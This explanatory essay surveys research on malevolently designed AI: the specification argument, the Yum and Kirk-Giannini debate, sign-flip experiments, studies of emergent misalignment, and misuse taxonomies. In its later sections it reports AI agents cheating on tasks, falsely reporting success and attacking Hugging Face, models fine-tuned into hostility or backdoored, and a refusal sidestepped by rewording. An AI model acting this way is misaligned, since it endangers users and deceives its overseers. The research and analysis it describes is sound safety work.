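
In his later work, Yampolskiy largely replaces the claim that malevolent design is the worst danger with the claim that nobody can control a superintelligence, whoever designs it. The table of contents of his 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, reflects this change. Routledge's page for the book lists "Pathways to Danger" as the seventh chapter, after chapters on why such systems are unpredictable, unverifiable and uncontrollable.

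He revises his view most clearly in an interview, Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy*. Asked to compare accidental with deliberate harm, he distinguished AI as a tool from AI as an agent. With tools, he said, malevolent intention is "strictly worse", because accidents usually have a limited scope and a malicious person can put a lot into an attack. With superintelligent agents, he doesn't expect much difference between destroying the planet by accident and doing it on purpose. This is what one would expect if extinction is the worst possible outcome, since malice could then only worsen outcomes short of it.

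He has also reversed his ranking of torture and extinction. In the same interview he calls mass suffering the worst outcome, above extinction, and says that either a malevolent payload or a mistake could cause it. On The Great Simplification (2026), a podcast recorded on 1 September, he said that it "can be worse than everyone dying". When the host, Nate Hagens, suggested that this would require sadism in the machine or in the people behind it, Yampolskiy said that scientific curiosity about pain was another possibility. His view that mass suffering could occur without malice partly weakens what might have been the strongest reason to single out malicious design.

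His use of the word "malevolent" has also changed. In 2015 he worried most about malevolent designers, but in an interview that The Singju Post reprinted, he says that it "doesn't take a malevolent human" to abuse the technology, because the technology has its own malevolent payload and decides what to do with it.

Yampolskiy still counts malicious people as a danger, but now as one source of failure among many. He told Hagens that open models amount to "giving intelligence weapons to psychopaths", which answers the question he and Pistono had left open in 2016. He also includes hackers and malevolent actors among the threats that a safe superintelligence would have to withstand for ever, without a single failure. "So it doesn't matter who builds it," he said of superintelligence, whether that is the United States, China or a company. He thinks a pause would not be enough and wants a permanent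 ban.

Yampolskiy's ban would cover only general superintelligence. He would keep narrow tools, each trained for one job, and his favourite example is a system that folds proteins. But by his own account, malice is the worse danger with tools. When Digital Disruption asked how AI might kill great numbers of people, he first described somebody using it as a tool to make a new virus. If the world adopted his ban and it held, his 2015 claim would become more plausible than it is now, at least for the damage that tools can do. As a partial safeguard, he proposes restricting the training data, since a system that has seen only chess is very unlikely to be any good at synthetic biology. That restriction would not help with a system trained on biology to cure diseases.

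## Whether a malevolent builder must first solve alignment

Many of the people most worried about AI believe that nobody knows how to give a very powerful system the goals its makers intend. If they are right, a doomsday cult faces the same difficulty as an honest company. It might tell a superintelligence to punish the wicked for ever, and get a machine that pursues an unrelated goal, such as covering the planet in solar panels. The difficulty that makes these people fear accidents would also offer some protection against malevolent builders, or at least against those who want something in particular.

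### The argument from specification

*Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, a 2022 forum post, puts this reasoning in terms of information. It concerns "hyperexistential" risk, the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, which the author considers worse than extinction. The post treats alignment as writing a goal into a machine bit by bit, where each bit answers one yes-or-no question. "Build us our perfect world" would take many thousands of bits because human preferences are complicated, and "Build us a hell" would take about as many because it is the same request with the sign flipped.

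Suppose a function *U* scores every possible future, and the perfect world scores highest. The function −*U* ranks the same futures in reverse, and a programmer who has written *U* can get it by adding a minus sign. Anyone able to build a hell could therefore almost certainly build a utopia. A builder whose tools are too crude for a utopia would not come close to a hell either, and would instead get a machine with more or less random preferences, which, according to the post, kills everyone "quickly and painlessly".

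The argument is right about −*U*, but maximising −*U* means producing the worst possible future, and a sadist would settle for less. A good life needs health, freedom, company and much else, while unending pain alone is enough to ruin one. The sadist's machine would have to recognise people, keep them alive and hurt them, but it could get everything else wrong. This goal is probably simpler to specify than a utopia, so there could be a period in which people can build a crude hell but not a decent world. It would still be hard to specify, because a machine with a slightly wrong definition of a person might torment things that aren't people.

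A builder who only wants to destroy has much less to solve. According to the post, a superintelligence with random preferences kills everyone, so a builder who wants everyone dead can skip alignment altogether. Even if random preferences are safer than that, "nobody is alive" is a simple goal, and defining "human" too broadly wouldn't defeat it. The AI might kill chimpanzees as well, but it would still kill every human.

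A commenter on the post argued that decent goals might be easier to instil than evil ones. Perhaps the first general AI systems will learn mainly from human writing and turn out reasonably safe, even if nobody can give them an arbitrary goal. The author replied that even the essay that introduced this idea, "alignment by default", gave it only about a 10% chance.

Another commenter doubted that fanatics have a coherent wish for hell, since the Taliban want unbelievers to suffer punishment but also want them to convert. The author answered that an obedient machine would carry out the order as its owner pictured it, contradictions included, without asking for a revision. That seems right if the machine is already obedient, but making it obedient is the hard part.

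### Which aims need precision

How much alignment a builder needs depends on what he loses if the system misses its target.

| Aim | What the system has to get right | What happens if it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Money or secrets | Rob other people, avoid notice and hand over the proceeds | The thief gets nothing, or becomes a victim |
| Victory in war | Tell enemies from friends, and stop on command | The army loses its own soldiers |
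| Permanent rule by one person | Obey him for decades while growing more capable | The dictator falls along with everyone else |
| A war that the faithful survive | Destroy most people and spare the right ones | The faithful die too |
| The collapse of industry, with survivors | Stop short of extinction, then shut itself down | Everyone dies, or the machines stay in charge |
| Endless suffering | Recognise people and keep them alive | The victims probably die |
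| An end to all suffering | Kill everyone and create no new minds that can suffer | Survivors suffer, or the machine's own creations do |
| Human extinction | Leave nobody alive | Often the same result, if the machine is powerful enough |
| Fame | Do something spectacular | The failure may still make the news |

Only the last two aims can be achieved without much precision. Negative utilitarians have good reason to avoid an uncontrolled machine, even if they may seem the most likely to want one, because it might fill the galaxy with suffering minds. Someone like Kaczynski, who wanted to abolish advanced technology, would have to build an advanced AI system to do it and then rely on that system to eliminate itself as well.

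Criminals need their AI to be about as well aligned as honest people do. According to the forum post, there is probably no simple order to a very powerful machine. Even "create a strawberry" has unspoken conditions, such as not murdering people to get it. An order to steal a million dollars also has them, such as not crashing the currency and not getting rid of the thief, who is the only witness who could identify the machine.

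A builder who wants extinction can skip solving alignment only if the system is powerful enough to kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing something else. ChaosGPT, whose stated goals included destroying humanity, achieved nothing. To end the world with a system of middling ability, the builder would need it to stick to a plan for months while other people tried to stop it.

### The argument from easy alignment

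Progress in alignment would remove whatever protection malevolent builders' incompetence now provides. The philosopher Inchul Yum (2024) argues this about language agents in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*. A language agent is built around a large language model and stores its beliefs, desires and plans as ordinary sentences in text files.

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that language agents would make alignment easier. With older methods, a builder had to turn his goal into a numerical reward, and systems found loopholes. In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for raising the red brick's underside, so it turned the red brick over. Another system learned to open chests with keys where keys were scarce, then kept hoarding keys where they were plentiful. A builder can give a language agent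 its goal in words, the agent can draw on common-sense knowledge of what keys are for, and people can read its plans.

Yum accepts all this and builds on it:

1. Language agents make it easier to align AI systems with human intentions.
2. If so, they also make it easier to align AI systems with intentions that are likely to harm humanity.
3. If so, they make harmful AI systems more likely, and the strategy of using them probably does humanity more harm than good.

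The first premise comes from the people Yum is criticising, so they can hardly reject it. The second follows if a method works for whoever uses it, because harmful intentions are also human intentions. Yum words the second premise to extend beyond villains to mischievous teenagers, drunks, and a well-meaning person who builds an AI to help a political party without knowing that its leaders are malicious.

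The last premise contains two claims, which Yum defends with different degrees of confidence. The "official claim" is that easier alignment raises the risk of malevolent systems. Armies, governments and criminals have reasons to want such systems (Yum cites Pistono and Yampolskiy), and a system that reliably follows orders is more useful to anyone. Even a mistaken belief that alignment had become easy might tempt people to try to build malevolent systems.

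Yum admits that it is more speculative to claim that the harm outweighs the good. The paper lists seven good outcomes, such as better cancer detection, and seven bad ones, such as new bioweapons. Yum argues that some of the bad outcomes are irreversible, that wrongdoers can move faster because they ignore regulators, and that causing harm is easier than sustaining a benefit.

Yum also answers four objections:

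- Developers could restrict language agents to responsible users. Yum replies that software leaks, that applicants lie, and that responsible people make mistakes.
- Developers could train the systems to refuse. Yum cites a journalist who failed to get a phishing email from ChatGPT, then easily got a convincing technical-support note that would serve the same purpose.
- Misaligned AI is dangerous enough already. Yum replies that its failures are often harmless, like a virtual assistant's irrelevant remarks about cheese, whereas a system aligned with a malicious operator will reliably try to do harm. Here Yum relies on Yampolskiy's claim that malevolent design is the most important problem.
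- Malicious people can already do about as much harm as they ever will. Yum replies that language agents help people who can't program, and that readable plans might reassure even a powerful organisation that was hesitating over a bioweapon.

### Kirk-Giannini's reply

In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini agrees that malicious use is a serious danger. He and Goldstein had deliberately left it out of their earlier argument, claiming only that language agents make it less likely that humans lose control of AI. He accepts that reducing one of these risks may increase the other, but rejects Yum's conclusion that alignment is likely to make the world less safe overall.

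He objects to the comparison. An alignment strategy improves safety if it makes a safe outcome more likely than it would be if AI research carried on at its normal pace without the strategy. Many entries in Yum's lists would appear either way. Surveillance and cancer detection depend on advances in computer vision and language models that will come whether or not anyone solves alignment, so they can't count for or against the strategy. It should be judged by how much it changes the probability and value of each outcome.

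Kirk-Giannini then points out that Yum's bad outcomes do not include a catastrophe from misaligned AI, although preventing one is the main reason for wanting alignment. To reach the pessimistic conclusion, Yum would have to show that alignment adds more expected harm from malicious people than it removes from misaligned AI. The remark about harmless failures comes closest to such an argument, but it draws on simple systems producing nonsense, while people who fear a misalignment catastrophe are thinking of advanced agents that do the wrong thing competently.

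Kirk-Giannini wins this exchange on the question of overall harm. Yum's point about irreversibility even turns against the conclusion once rogue AI is on the list, because extinction by a misaligned machine can't be undone either. But he shows only that Yum's conclusion lacks support. He gives no estimate of his own, and the answer could go either way, as these invented probabilities of an equally severe catastrophe suggest:

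| | From misalignment | From malice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High accident risk, no alignment strategy | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| High accident risk, with the strategy | 4% | 3% | 7% |
| Low accident risk, no alignment strategy | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Low accident risk, with the strategy | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8% |

In both pairs, the strategy cuts the risk of an accident by 60% and triples the risk from malice. This makes the world safer if accidents were likely to begin with and more dangerous otherwise. Yum's official claim holds in both cases, since the risk from malice rises.

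The exchange also leaves out malicious builders who fail to get the system they wanted. Without good alignment methods, they may end up with a powerful system whose goals nobody chose, which could itself be catastrophic. Easier alignment would make some of these builders more dangerous by helping them get what they want, but it would make others less dangerous, such as a gang that wanted money and would get it instead of an uncontrollable machine.

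Neither philosopher questions the premise that language agents make alignment easy, though later events give some reason to question it. Most leading AI agents now work roughly as Yum describes, taking orders in plain language and writing out their reasoning. Spies deceived Claude Code in 2025, confirming Yum's worry about malicious users. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also received their task in words, and they cheated anyway because training had rewarded cheating. Investigators could read the agents' plans afterwards, but that did not prevent the attack.

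### Good behaviour with the sign reversed

Two older experiments show how little may separate a helpful system from a harmful one. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) used two humanoid robots in an arena with two buttons on the floor, one that brought a reward and one that brought a penalty. A red robot stood in for a human who didn't know which button was which, and a blue robot acted as an assistant that had this information.

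About once a second, the assistant worked out where the "human" was heading and considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button. It predicted where each action would leave both robots, and scored a robot's final position by its distance *d*, in metres, from the wrong button:

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

A robot standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one a metre away scores almost 1. The ethical assistant chose the action with the highest score for the human. When the human walked towards the wrong button, the assistant waved its arms and pointed to the correct button.

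Vanderelst and Winfield then changed a single line of code. When the assistant maximised its own score instead, it went to the rewarded button and disregarded the human. When it maximised the negative of the human's score, it became what they call aggressive, though it gained nothing by this. It pointed to the wrong button whenever the human was about to choose correctly, and did nothing when the human was already making a mistake.

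The experiment illustrates the specification argument almost perfectly, since the robot can use the same knowledge to make someone win or lose. But the robot's values were in one labelled line of code, easy for anyone with the code to find. Modern language models have no such line, and their values, to the extent they have any, are spread across billions of weights. The robot also chose among only five actions in a game with two outcomes, and the human was a machine programmed to believe whatever the robot pointed at.

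OpenAI's sign error of 2019, which produced a model that wrote only sexually explicit text, comes closer to modern practice. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) explains why the model didn't produce rubbish. The researchers were training it to maximise a score of roughly *r* − *βK*, where *r* was a prediction of how much human raters would like a text, *K* measured how far the model had drifted from natural language, and *β* set the weight of that penalty.

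The bug reversed the sign of the whole score and also the sign of the penalty within it. The two reversals cancelled for the penalty, so the model maximised −*r* − *βK*, and training favoured fluent text that raters would like least. The paper calls the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". If the bug had reversed only the whole score, training would have favoured text that was both disliked and unnatural, and the output would have been incoherent.

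The ratings that OpenAI had gathered to make the model pleasant were therefore enough to make it unpleasant. But the model was bad only by its raters' standards. A malevolent builder who reversed the sign of the reward in a commercial chatbot's training would get the opposite of what its raters liked. The result might be rude, useless or obscene and have little to do with the builder's plans.

In *The AI Alignment Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, Robert West and Roland Aydin extend the idea into a general warning that better-aligned models may be easier to misalign. They argue that knowing what is good requires knowing what is bad, and that alignment training sharpens a model's sense of the difference and separates it from everything else the model knows. An adversary may then find it easier to reverse good and bad in the model's behaviour while leaving its other abilities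 intact. Their worry is that villains will subvert an aligned model, rather than borrow the methods of alignment as Yum fears.

Their column is an opinion piece and uses "may" throughout. One later result points the other way, though it isn't a reply to them. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) compared how firmly several models held to the recommendation that alignment training favours. A version of Llama without that training favoured it in 10 of 20 scenarios, and the trained version in 19. The trained models also changed their answers less readily under pressure. In 59 of 60 test conditions with Claude, none of 50 sampled answers switched to the other option. These tests applied pressure to finished models, so they don't show whether someone who could alter the model itself would find a well-aligned one easier to reverse.

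### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model could turn broadly hostile without anyone reversing a sign or asking for hostility. They further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that had undisclosed security holes. When asked about other things, the model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or argued for eradicating humanity. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

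In their control experiments, models trained on secure code did not change in this way. Models trained on the same faulty code mostly did not change either when the request presented it as material for a security course. As *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) puts it, whatever the training installs, "it is not the code". One explanation is that the model treats the examples as evidence about what sort of character would write them. A teacher may write faulty code for a class, but someone who secretly gives it to a customer is probably dishonest in other ways too.

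Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment on four model families. Another model graded the answers to eight open-ended questions from 0 to 100, where a higher mark means better aligned:

| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
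| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 OpenAI paper by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, reports the same effect without code, after training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ways to make money fast, a model that had learned to give bad advice about cars proposed robbing a bank. Subtle errors in the advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

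Wang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model sees no sample answers and only receives a score for each answer it gives. When they rewarded wrong answers, broad misalignment appeared again. A score contains far less information than a written example, so they suggest that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. Some of the retrained models described themselves in their written reasoning as having a "bad boy persona".

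This changes the specification argument, because the builder doesn't have to supply the many thousands of bits that describe a villain if the model has already learned them from its training data. He only has to point to the villain. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villainous characters and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found a common pattern behind bad training in four unrelated domains. Keeping that pattern out during training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to an untouched model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

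The same short cut helps honest developers, since models have also read about many kind and conscientious people. Building a good AI may therefore still be about as hard as building an evil one, with both much easier than the forum post assumed. The short cut also counts against a strong form of alignment by default, because models learn about malevolent characters as well as good ones from human writing.

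Wang and colleagues effectively tested the alignment paradox, though not by design. If safety training made models easier to misalign, models without it should be more resistant. Training on sample answers misaligned both kinds of model to a similar degree. With reinforcement learning, the models without safety training became substantially more misaligned. Neither result fits the paradox. The test isn't decisive, because a model without safety training has still been trained on enough text to distinguish good from bad.

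### How robust the effect is

Later work has found the effect less uniform than early reports suggested. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained one mid-sized model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The model became misaligned, recovered after only 40 safe examples, and then seemed to resist further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the recovered model became misaligned again. They call the phenomenon extremely brittle, although a single model is limited evidence for that.

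The largest comparison so far is Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open models on each of thirteen bad datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out items from the same subject as the training. If *r* is the rate of bad behaviour before training and *r*′ the rate afterwards, their measure is

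Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

A model that goes from 20% to 60% has worsened by half the maximum possible amount, so its Δ is 0.5. The average Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with Llama-3.3-70B at 0.306 and Gemma-4-31B at 0.079. Size made no clear difference. The two newest models were the most resistant, which is encouraging, but the training method reached only part of Qwen's network because of its unusual design, and this may explain its low score. Ministral also lost some of its general ability, so some of its high score may reflect incompetence.

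Training on insecure code, the original method, had surprisingly little effect here. Averaged over the eight models, it produced a rate of zero on the eight questions that Costa and Vicente had also used, although discrimination still rose on the larger test. The training settings and the choice of model evidently matter a great deal. Each combination had only one training run, and AI models did the grading.

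Domingues and colleagues consider the cause of emergent misalignment unsettled. Some researchers attribute it to a stored persona, some to the intention that the training examples imply, and some to the training process itself. They also note that further training can weaken a model's safety training and make it refuse less, which is a simpler and better-established problem.

### From bad behaviour to a chosen goal

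Making a model behave badly is not hard, since researchers have done it by accident. But most of the aims in the table require systems that do particular bad things for particular people, and emergent misalignment is a poor way to get one. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it also gave its own users lethal advice. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes research suggesting that this spillover is natural, because general badness is a more stable result of such training than badness confined to one task. A fraudster who trained a model to cheat his customers might find that it gives him bad advice too.

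A hostile model will also not necessarily obey a hostile master. Rao and colleagues' misaligned model gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but a standard set of harmful requests showed no strong change in its willingness to help with them. Among the eight behaviours Domingues and colleagues measured, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rose least in the overall rankings, with an average Δ of no more than 0.176 in any model.

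These models also don't keep to a character consistently. Costa and Vicente had their models answer a moral questionnaire in the roles of 100 different people, ten times each. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the most extreme rating on the scale 73% of the time, up from 19%. Its answers also became less repeatable. For 109 of 3,000 combinations of role and question, its ratings on different attempts were at least four points apart on a scale of 0 to 5, compared with two combinations after training on secure code and none before either training. Secure code also made answers less stable, so the harmful material doesn't account for all of the change. Still, a malevolent AI whose judgments kept changing would have trouble carrying out a long plan.

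The damage can also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues used about 200 good examples to restore a model that had been trained on insecure code. This helps an honest company that discovers the problem, but a malevolent builder who relied on this kind of training would have to worry that someone else could get hold of his system and retrain it to be good.

A builder could train for a chosen behaviour more deliberately. Anthropic trained models to insert flaws in code when they saw a hidden cue, which shows that this works for a narrow behaviour. But nobody has publicly shown a capable system that pursues a large harmful goal for months, adapts when its plans fail and keeps the same goal throughout. The published tests of emergent misalignment mostly grade answers to questions, so they can't show whether such a system is possible.

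For now, a malevolent builder would have to use much the same methods as everyone else, with the same faults. A system rewarded for sabotage may learn to fake the evidence of it, much as Claude Code reported false successes to the spies who used it. A cult would have to catch this itself, because it couldn't hire outside testers as an honest company can.

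## How deliberate malevolence relates to the later category of misuse

Most writers on AI risk now use the terms "misuse" or "malicious use", meaning harm that people deliberately cause with AI, instead of "malevolent AI". The change began in 2018, two years after Pistono and Yampolskiy's paper, and Yampolskiy took part in it. The newer terms suggest someone using a tool that somebody else made, whereas Pistono and Yampolskiy set out to study whoever builds the AI.

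### Four definitions

In February 2017 a workshop in Oxford brought together experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. The report that followed, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* by Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), has 26 authors, including Yampolskiy and Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI. They define malicious use loosely, as any practice "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society", and judge the harm from the victim's point of view. This deals with Yampolskiy's puzzle about the two systems that enforce Sharia law and liberal democracy, because a dissenter who goes to prison is a victim whatever the builder believes.

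Despite its name, the misuse category covers making AI systems as well as using them. Brundage and colleagues consider anyone who deploys AI technology, or compromises an AI system, to undermine someone else's security. One of their opening examples is criminals who train machines to hack, which is a case of making. They also include data poisoning, which Yampolskiy had put in cell a of his matrix. But they don't separate makers from users, and their argument doesn't depend on the difference.

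*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) excludes more of the older idea through its time limit than through its definition. It considers only technology that existed in 2018 or was plausible within five years, so the malevolent superintelligence that fills much of the 2016 paper is out of scope. It also describes AI safety as a neighbouring field that deals with unintended harm. In 2015 Yampolskiy, one of its co-authors, had called malevolent design the most important problem in AI safety, but under this division it falls outside the field.

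The vocabulary had not settled yet. Brundage and colleagues mention "unintentional forms of AI misuse such as algorithmic bias", which would now sound like a contradiction. A year later, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) reported that analysts usually divided the risks into accidents and misuse. It defined misuse risk as the possibility that people use AI unethically, with malice as the clearest case, and accident risk as harm from systems that behave in unintended ways.

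They thought this division missed a good deal, so they added a third kind of risk, called structural, in which a technology changes circumstances so that even careful and decent people make dangerous choices. On one reading of the First World War, the railways had this effect. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and all at once, so the trains helped to spread the war even though they ran as designed and nobody misused them.

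Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition of misuse covers using AI but does not mention building it. For them, the typical culprit in misuse is a malicious individual, whose motives, incentives or access could be changed, and the typical culprit in an accident is an engineer, who could be made more patient, competent or cautious. An engineer who is malicious has the motive associated with misuse and the job associated with accidents, and the usual remedies for either would work poorly on him because he already has access and greater competence would make him more dangerous.

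The structural view also changes how one sees the armies on the 2016 list. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the US would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. An army in that position builds a harmful system on purpose, but its generals may wish that neither side had one. *Unethical Research* leaves this case out because it gives the military's motive as dominance.

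*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that draws on their work, defines misuse more narrowly, as AI systems "being used for some malicious purpose". This is close to what most people now mean by the term. It leaves out users who are merely unethical and, like the earlier definition, doesn't mention the people who build the system.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, brought the maker back. They divide the dangers into four categories by cause, and cite Yampolskiy's taxonomy for the division. The four causes are the columns of his matrix, but some of the contents have changed almost beyond recognition:

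| Cause | Examples in the 2015 matrix | Category in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | Weapons, sabotage, hacking | Malicious use |
| Environment | A signal from extraterrestrials, a cosmic ray | AI race, in which competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems |
| By mistake | Bugs, badly weighted objectives | Organisational risks, such as accidents, leaks and poor security |
| Independently | A system that improves itself and acquires its own goals | Rogue AIs |

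Hendrycks and colleagues place autonomous weapons, which Yampolskiy put at the top of the "on purpose" column, mainly under the AI race. They move badly chosen objectives from mistakes to rogue AIs. They also drop the rows of the matrix, which recorded whether a system became dangerous before or after deployment, so a system built to do harm and one that somebody later turned to harm now fall into the same category.

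"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" defines malicious use as individuals or groups intentionally using AIs to cause harm. But it also includes the release of AI agents, warning that people "could build AIs that pursue dangerous goals" and that malicious actors could intentionally create rogue AIs. Its example is ChaosGPT, which it treats as a warning about more capable successors. Its category therefore covers making malevolent AI as well as using AI to cause harm, and is the only one of the four to describe malevolent AI more or less as Pistono and Yampolskiy did in 2016.

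Misuse also covers people who aren't malicious in any ordinary sense. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about "accelerationists", who want AI to develop as fast as possible with no restrictions, and about people who have become attached to a chatbot and want it to be free. They quote Richard Sutton, a leading AI scientist, who thinks AI will inevitably succeed humanity and that "we should not resist succession". Someone who released a powerful system because he expected it to displace humans would meet the intent test for malevolence, even if he thought the result was noble, but someone who freed a chatbot out of affection would not.

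One of their cases shows how easily making a harmful AI can be mistaken for misusing one. In 2022 researchers took an AI system that designed medicines and penalised toxic molecules, and changed it to reward toxicity. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers had changed the system's objective, as Yampolskiy's hacker did when he deleted the minus sign from the cancer program, though Hendrycks and colleagues present the case as a possible use of AI. The researchers meant it as a warning, so it belongs with the harmful models built for study.

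The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups its risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its four headings under malicious use are AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. These are kinds of harm, so they apply whether an attacker trained his own model or rented one, but none is about building a hostile system. The report does consider people who might deliberately set an AI system against human control, but it lists the resulting loss of control as a malfunction, which is odd because the system would be working as its maker intended.

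There is no agreed principle for choosing between these arrangements. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews about a dozen such schemes and finds the choice of categories "fairly subjective". One scheme puts accidents and malicious misuse on one path and misaligned AI on another. Another ignores intention and sorts catastrophes by how capable the AI is and by who has agency (people, the AI, both, many agents or nobody).

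### What became of the matrix

The most direct successor to the matrix is a database. In 2024 researchers at MIT and elsewhere began to collect every published classification of AI risks they could find. The March 2026 version of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,725 risks from 74 documents. To sort the risks by cause, the researchers started from an existing scheme and altered it until the risks fitted. They chose Yampolskiy's because other researchers cited it often and it was simple and comprehensive, with adequate definitions.

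The coders soon ran into trouble with his columns, which combine several things. "On purpose" describes an intention, "environment" describes a source, and "independently" describes who acted. They first split the columns into cause and intent. Then they found "cause" too vague, since an intention is also a cause, and replaced it with the question of who acted. After three rounds of changes they had three questions:

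- **Entity:** did a human or an AI system cause the risk by a decision or action?
- **Intent:** was the outcome an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
- **Timing:** did the risk occur before or after deployment?

Each question also has an "other" answer, for risks that are unclear or fit both. Slattery and colleagues had enough information to code 1,480 of the risks. They found 35% intentional, 35% unintentional and 30% other. Only 13% were pre-deployment, against 62% post-deployment and 25% other. The intentional risks divide like this, as shares of the whole:

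| Who acted, intentionally | Before deployment | After deployment | Both or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2% | 18% | 3% |
| AI systems | Under 2% | 5% | 3% |
| Other | Under 2% | 2% | Under 2% |

The most common combination in the database is a human who acts intentionally after deployment. Roughly thirty risks involve a human who acts intentionally before deployment, the category that would include Yampolskiy's malevolent designers.

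Slattery and colleagues code 35% of the risks as intentional, but not all of these involve malice. Their coding allows an AI system to have intentions of its own. They first coded Yampolskiy's "independently" column as unintentional because no person meant the harm, but in the final version they code about half of the risks from AI pursuing its own goals as an AI acting intentionally. Humans account for about 23 of the 35 percentage points, and some of those people mean no harm. For example, an employer who replaces his staff with software expects the job losses, so the coders can mark them as intentional.

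The timing question has also changed meaning. Yampolskiy asked when a system became dangerous, whereas Slattery and colleagues ask when the risk occurs. Yampolskiy never defined deployment, but Slattery and colleagues define it as the point when end users, and not only developers, are using the product. A robot soldier is dangerous from the day its makers finish it, but it kills people after its army has deployed it. A writer who describes the killing is therefore describing a post-deployment risk, even though the makers planned it from the start, so the 2% probably undercounts purpose-built systems.

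They illustrate his original scheme with someone who uses a language model to generate fake news for political gain. They rightly put this in cell b, which includes harmful orders to an unaltered system. The same model can also help other customers with harmless tasks, such as writing a wedding speech. The matrix therefore included ordinary misuse from the beginning, in the cell beside malevolent design, and misuse later became the larger category.

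The database also sorts risks by the harm they do, and one of its seven domains is "Malicious actors & misuse". This domain contains 16% of the risks, and 73% of the documents mention it. The definitions of its three subdivisions all begin with "Using AI systems to". The database puts sabotage and other attacks on AI systems under privacy and security, and AI systems that pursue their own goals under safety failures. The risks in Yampolskiy's "on purpose" column are therefore spread across at least two domains, and a third covers what a malevolent system might do once nobody controlled it.

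The coders likewise split the risks in Yampolskiy's paper across four of their 24 subdomains: attacks on AI systems, fraud and manipulation, AI with goals of its own, and lack of capability. They put none under weapons and mass harm, although robot soldiers and cyber weapons are the first examples in cell a. This may be because a single reviewer coded each risk and had to choose one subdomain for it.

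All these figures count the risks that writers have listed, and Slattery and colleagues did not try to record how likely or severe each one is. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* applies the same questions to reported incidents. In one edition, 51% of the incidents were intentional and only 2% occurred before deployment. Of 426 incidents under malicious actors and misuse, 329 were frauds, scams or targeted manipulation, and the most common purpose of the systems involved was to generate deepfake videos. News reports favour such cases because a fraud has a victim who complains, whereas a hostile model on a private computer may have no witness.

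### Whether misuse absorbed the older idea

Arguably, nothing important was lost in the change. Both categories separate intended from unintended harm, which is the distinction people need for most purposes. A hospital that loses its records to an extortionist gains little from learning whether he trained his own model. Most of the documented criminal cases also involve repurposed systems, like the coding assistant that the GTG-1002 spies used, so a category centered on building malevolent AI would have left out much of the harm of the past three years.

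Making and using have also become harder to tell apart. In 2015 a person who wanted an AI with a bad goal would have had to write one, or at least alter the code. The owner of ChaosGPT typed a few sentences into a program that was already running, and he could be called either a user or a maker. "Just add goals" software was always going to produce such borderline cases. If the difference between making and using comes down to the wording of a prompt, it's hard to see why each should have its own literature.

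But this works only while someone directs the system. The word "use" implies a user, and a malevolent AI may go on acting after its maker has lost or given up control of it. A cult that released a capable agent with orders to spread and destroy would be misusing AI on the first day. A month later, the police might have arrested every member, but the agent would still be running. It would then be a rogue AI as Hendrycks and colleagues use the term, except that it would have no flaw to correct. This can happen even with much simpler software. Conficker, a computer worm that appeared in 2008, was still on large numbers of computers a decade later, long after its creators seem to have abandoned it.

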